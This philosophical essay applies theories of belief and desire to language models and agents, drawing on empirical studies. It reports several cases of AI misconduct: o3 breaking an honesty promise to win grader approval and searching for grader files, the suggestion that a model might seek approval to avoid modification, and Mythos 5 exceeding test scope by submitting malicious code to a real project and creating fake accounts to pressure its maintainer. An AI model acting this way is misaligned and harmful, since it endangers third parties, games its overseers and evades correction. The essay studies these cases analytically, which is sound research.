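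Dung has a better answer to the numbered argument. He points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral knowledge will cause. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might give sound advice and be completely unmoved by it. The internalist would say that such a professor either isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything or doesn't fully grasp the words. Dung finds it "not comforting" that the internalist would say the same about a machine that announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

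This casts doubt on the second premise. If sincere moral judgement requires motivation, we can't assume that a machine will make such judgements just because it is good at finding things out. A rationalist may answer that a machine that doesn't make them lacks some knowledge and so isn't truly superintelligent. Bostrom can accept that use of the word "superintelligent", since he claims only that a mind could be extremely good at prediction and planning without that knowledge.

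Dung also argues from reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes better at whatever earns it reward and developers can choose nearly any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points, although it made no sense as a way to play. Dung takes this to show that skill and goals are independent in such systems. He admits that the evidence may not extend to other kinds of training, and the Scientist AI would learn without rewards for what its answers bring about. The game-playing systems therefore don't show what moral knowledge would do to the Predictor.

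The Predictor's designers don't expect moral knowledge to move it to act. LawZero says that it could forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. It also might not learn which moral claims are true. "Torture is wrong" would enter its data as something a person had said, and Bengio and colleagues say that even if such claims are true or false, the system isn't guaranteed to converge on the right answer.

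Suppose it did, and it gave a probability of 0.98 to the claim that somebody ought to bring the patient his pill. It would output 0.98 if a nurse asked, but otherwise the number would have no effect, because nothing in the program turns a high probability of this kind into a movement or a call for help.

A programmer could add a rule that the machine does something whenever the probability that it ought to do it rises above 0.95. The machine would then call the nurse because of what it had concluded about right and wrong. A Humean would probably say that the programmer had given it a standing desire to do what is right. A rationalist could answer that the rule sets no particular end, and that having such a rule is what makes a mind practically rational. They would agree on what the program contains, and that before the programmer added the rule, the machine could have learned any number of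 moral truths without calling anyone.

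## Whether language models have beliefs without desires

LawZero has not finished the Predictor, but engineers have for years been building machines that output only probabilities. One such machine is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, before further training as an assistant or agent. If any existing machine has beliefs without desires, a base model is the obvious candidate. Further training may change that, and researchers have begun to test the resulting models.

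### How a base model produces text

A base model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as just this set of probabilities. If the text is "Smoke was coming under the door, so she ran down the", the model might give "stairs" a probability of 0.7, "hall" 0.2 and "garden" 0.1. Separate code, called the sampler, then picks a token, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model.

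The sampler can either pick the likeliest token every time or draw one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the random draw favours the likeliest token. The code raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the three numbers become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01 before rescaling, so the chance of "stairs" rises from 0.70 to 0.91. At T = 2 it falls to 0.52, but the model's own estimate is 0.70 in every case.

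These estimates have the direction of fit of a belief. If the next word in a training document is "hall", training changes the model to make "hall" more probable and leaves the document unchanged. The model is like Anscombe's detective, whose list has to match what the shopper buys. The sampler isn't like the shopper, who buys things to match his own list, because it draws each token in the same way whatever the token means.

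In active inference, a prediction can serve as a goal, but only if it resists contrary evidence. A base model's predictions don't, so they aren't goals in this sense. In an example from Andreas, a sentence begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and the sampler happens to pick "sentient". The model then predicts what a person who thinks rutabagas are sentient would write, rather than steering the text back towards something more sensible.

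It is less clear what a base model believes. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. The documents didn't identify their authors, but after five propositions Andreas could read the author's type off the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed that state at its average for the first type of author, the model produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the model as a whole has no opinion about the propositions, because it only represents the opinions of whichever author's text it is continuing. So a base model may have many beliefs about what people write but few about anything else.

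A model can also represent an author's desires. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the model wrote praise or complaints respectively. Andreas argues that such a state affects the model's text as an author's intention affects hers. Someone who defines desires purely by their effects might then conclude that the model wants to praise the product.

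But Andreas also suggests a rough test that supports the opposite conclusion. A belief carries information about what a system has observed, whereas a desire is independent of those observations and carries information about what the system will do. The first half of a review determines the value of Radford's unit, so by this test the unit represents a belief about the reviewer. Similarly, a novelist can know that a character wants an inheritance, and write his next line accordingly, without wanting it herself. The test isn't exact, because people's desires also depend on what they have observed, but a person's final desires don't usually reverse when she reads a different page.

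### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether some code runs. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common version also penalises the model for moving far from where it started. If training worked perfectly, this version would multiply each answer's old probability by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the results so they sum to 1.

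Suppose a model is asked for the way out of the burning house, and it recommends the safe staircase with probability 0.2 and the blocked one with probability 0.8. The grader scores these answers 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Multiplying the safe answer's 0.2 by e², or about 7.39, gives 1.48, while the other stays at 0.8. After rescaling the two values to sum to 1, the model recommends the safe staircase with probability 0.65.

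This formula doesn't refer to a goal. The model might have become better at working out which stairs are safe, picked up a habit of giving that answer, or acquired a goal, such as keeping people safe or getting a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin happened to be. They also point out that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing reward.

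On Schroeder's theory, a released language model may want nothing. He holds that to want something is for it to drive a certain kind of learning. A grader's score does drive learning during training, but the grader is outside the model, and the learning normally stops before the model is released. If a desire is instead any state that sets a goal, training could give the model a desire that keeps operating after the grading ends.

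### Goals in a text file

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. A pure intellect would have internal representations but no dispositions to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that a language agent has both. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as sentences and uses the model to decide what to do next.

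Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with such agents. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into the plan.

The agent wanted the party by Stalnaker's definition, since it was disposed to do what would bring one about if its beliefs were true. Dennett's approach gives the same result, because the long list of conversations makes little sense without the goal. Jerry Fodor required beliefs and desires to be inner states that have meaning, cause behaviour and work roughly as everyday psychology describes. The sentences in the agent's memory seem to meet all three conditions. But if desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure at it, an agent that feels nothing has no desires,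 and Schwitzgebel's account would make it at best a borderline believer. It may also lack beliefs and desires under theories that define mental states by the details of human psychology.

A Humean would see this as a very clear case. If the programmers deleted the sentence about the party, the agent would know just as much about its neighbours but would have no reason to invite them. But the language model inside the agent processes "You want to hold a party" much as it processes "The café opens at eight". It predicts what somebody with that goal would do, and the program carries out the prediction. The desire, if there is one, belongs to the whole agent, and the model could still be a pure intellect.

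The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" misleads people who worry about what AI wants. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every context and come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, from the narrow targets that people program into machines. He argues that AI systems only appear to deceive people, because nothing about a system's future depends on whether the deception works. He also says that these systems would stay idle forever if nobody asked them anything.

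Boudry may be right that language models lack the first kind of goal, but Humeans don't require it for desire. A wish that a friend's paper turn out to be correct is a desire, though it has nothing to do with survival. Sitting idle is also weak evidence that a model lacks desires. The patient LD did nothing until somebody prompted him, and that didn't settle whether he had a calm desire to cooperate. A system that needs a prompt to start might still have a goal once it has started.

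One of Boudry's readers objected that AI agents already pursue goals for an hour or so, and that the length of the tasks they can manage keeps doubling. More generally, the forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* calls it almost tautological that skill at long tasks goes with behaviour that looks like wanting. This is plausible for tasks with obstacles, because finishing them means finding other routes to the same result. Yet the agent in Smallville did a long task with a goal its programmers had typed in, so the correlation doesn't show whether the language model had any goals of its own.

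### What models report about their motivation

If a person wrote what a language model writes, we would assume that she wanted to help and believed that her words would. Frankish (2024, *What are large language models doing?*) asks whether we should assume the same about the model. As with Hume's calm passions, behaviour alone won't answer this, so we need some other sign of a desire.

Self-reports might be such a sign. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's first and second ratings of the same tasks. They were high for explaining code and low for counting to a billion. In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told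 them to choose one from each pair and do it, but stopped them once they had chosen. When a model chose the same task from a pair twice, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

A Humean can say that one desire caused both the rating and the choice. A rationalist can say instead that the models judged some tasks more worthwhile and that this judgement moved them. The ratings aren't enough to show which is right, because interest, challenge and value rose and fell together and formed a single factor, labelled "want".

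They also cannot distinguish a motive from an imitation of motivated people. The models were trained on text containing many complaints about tedious work, and a model that predicts what people write would rate such work low and avoid it when offered something else. One result supports this reading. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. For volunteering at an animal shelter, people expected high motivation from humans and low motivation from AI systems. The models reported high motivation, even though they could not physically do the work.

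The ratings also modestly predicted how well the models did. Their correlations with overall performance were between 0.33 and 0.41, so they account for at most 17% of the variation. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since a model that can't count to a billion will both rate that task low and do it badly.

To get round this, the researchers put the same short message in front of different tasks. A promise of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task, but encouraging messages in general had mixed effects on the work itself. Discouraging messages reliably reduced effort and quality. One said that the task was probably too hard and that "there is no point in trying hard". A person who read this might become discouraged. A model might also treat it as information about how much work the user expects, and an obedient system would then do less even if it had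 no interest in any task.

### Walking into walls

A smaller experiment tried to measure beliefs and preferences separately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to estimate what it believed about its position, and they estimated its values by looking for the numbers that best explained its moves.

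The main measure is the gap in expected value, given the model's estimated beliefs, between the best move and the move it made. Suppose the model is 0.8 sure that the key is on its right. If reaching the key is worth 1 and any other square is worth 0, moving right is worth 0.8. If it moves up instead, where there is certainly no key, the gap is 0.8.

The researchers compared moves the model had to make immediately with moves it made after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. Better knowledge of its position doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the classifiers could recover less information about that position after the reasoning. The model's preferred move also changed often during reasoning, but only 14 of 682 such changes coincided with a change in whether any of its answers about its current situation was correct. In three cases the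 model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway.

This resembles the man in the burning house who knows where the stairs are and doesn't use them. A Humean could say that the model knew about the wall but had too little desire to reach the goal, or a stronger desire for something else. But the model gave its reports in separate runs, so the information may have been available when it answered a question but not used when it chose a move. Chance could also explain the move, because the sampler drew the words of the model's reasoning at random, and an unlucky sentence could have sent it the wrong way.

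We can't tell from the estimated values which explanation is right. Okcu and colleagues inferred them from the model's moves, using a method that would assign values to almost anything that moves, including a toy car that turns at random. The charge of triviality therefore applies to these values too. The researchers accept that they found inferred preferences and not the model's true values.

Another of their results better supports the rationalists. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning with a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had given the move it originally chose a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the inserted one. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time, whereas a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. A bare statement about what to do seems to have been enough to change the model's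 choice, much as Gibbons thinks "I ought to" should lead a reasonable person to act. A Humean will answer that the instructions had already given the model a goal and that the sentence was about the means. Or perhaps neither belief nor desire was involved, since in most writing a person who calls a move correct then makes it.

### Changing a belief to look for a desire

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to test for a desire without inferring it from a single action. Changing what a person believes her teacher likes should change what she does if she wants the teacher's approval, but should make no difference if she doesn't care about the teacher. They applied this test to a model, with its grader in the teacher's place.

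Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version of the documents, graders preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. In the second version, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what graders and users liked, never how models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Graders and users had to disagree because otherwise a model that wants to help users might take the graders' tastes as evidence of what users like.

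The main subject was OpenAI's o3, tested at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model sided with the grader more often at later stages. In one test, it had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
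|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The Humean theory explains this. The model had read the same documents at both stages and so should have gained similar beliefs, but those beliefs had a much larger effect at the later stage. Reinforcement learning seems to have added a desire for the grader's approval, which combines with whatever the model believes the grader likes.

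Another explanation is that the later model may have absorbed the documents better, so that its beliefs were firmer but its desires were the same. The coding tests count against this, because when the documents set users against the company's leaders or against European law, the effects changed comparatively little over training. The early model might also have wanted approval as much as the later one did but cared more about honesty, which would have kept the difference in its behaviour small.

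A rationalist could propose that training changed which beliefs move the model, so that the belief "the grader rewards this" came to produce action without any desire. The model would then resemble Sinhababu's Angels more than someone who craves approval. It might even resemble Quinn's man with the radios, having only a disposition to do whatever graders reward. But we expected a man who really wanted radios on to try a locked door, and these models did something similar when they looked for the grader's files and read them, in up to a third of runs on some tests. Such searching is better evidence of a goal than simple compliance is, though training may have rewarded the searching too.

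The test can't show whether the desire would be final or instrumental. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and so protect some other aim, and that its behavior would look the same in either case while a grader is present.

### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and in one run it submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating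 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The model's written reasoning had treated the maintainer as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode offline to find out whether this mistake explained the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

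After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm.

A Humean would say that the model had the right belief but lacked a strong enough desire to go with it. An internalist can reply as Kennett and Fine did about EVR, who gave good answers on paper while his life fell apart. On this view, the model condemned the attack when asked in a separate run, but may not have made that judgement while it was attacking. In many of the attacks, its reasoning never mentioned harm. A follower of McDowell might add that the model never saw the maintainer as a person it could hurt.

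The model's excuses suggest that something was pushing it towards the attack. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI system because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. The model also reached that conclusion more often as it got further into the task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the assigned task. Sinhababu would expect a desire to direct attention in this way, so the bias adds to the evidence of desire that the attack itself provides. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people often write excuses and a model could have learned to produce them without wanting anything.

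Even if the model did want to finish the task, the steady rate of attack doesn't show that it was indifferent to harm. Suppose it values finishing at 10, harming a stranger at −4, and giving up at 0. Attacking is then worth 9.2 if it thinks the chance of harm is 0.2, and 6 if it is certain of harm. Both are better than giving up, so it attacks either way, just as it would if it gave harm no weight. Some considerations could stop it, since the explicit prohibition did so in 22 of 25 runs.

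In a second experiment with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. When they held back, Opus 5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5 therefore seems to have an aversion to such attacks that Mythos 5 lacks. But Anthropic's newer models also more often identified the exercise as a test of their conduct, and a desire only to pass the test would have led to the same restraint.

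Salamone found out what his rats preferred by removing the barrier in front of the larger portion of food. A similar test would give a model two equally easy ways to finish its task, only one of which harms somebody. If harm subtracted 4, the model would choose the harmless way every time, and if harm subtracted nothing, it would have no reason to prefer either. But a model that had only learned to write like considerate people would probably choose the harmless way too.
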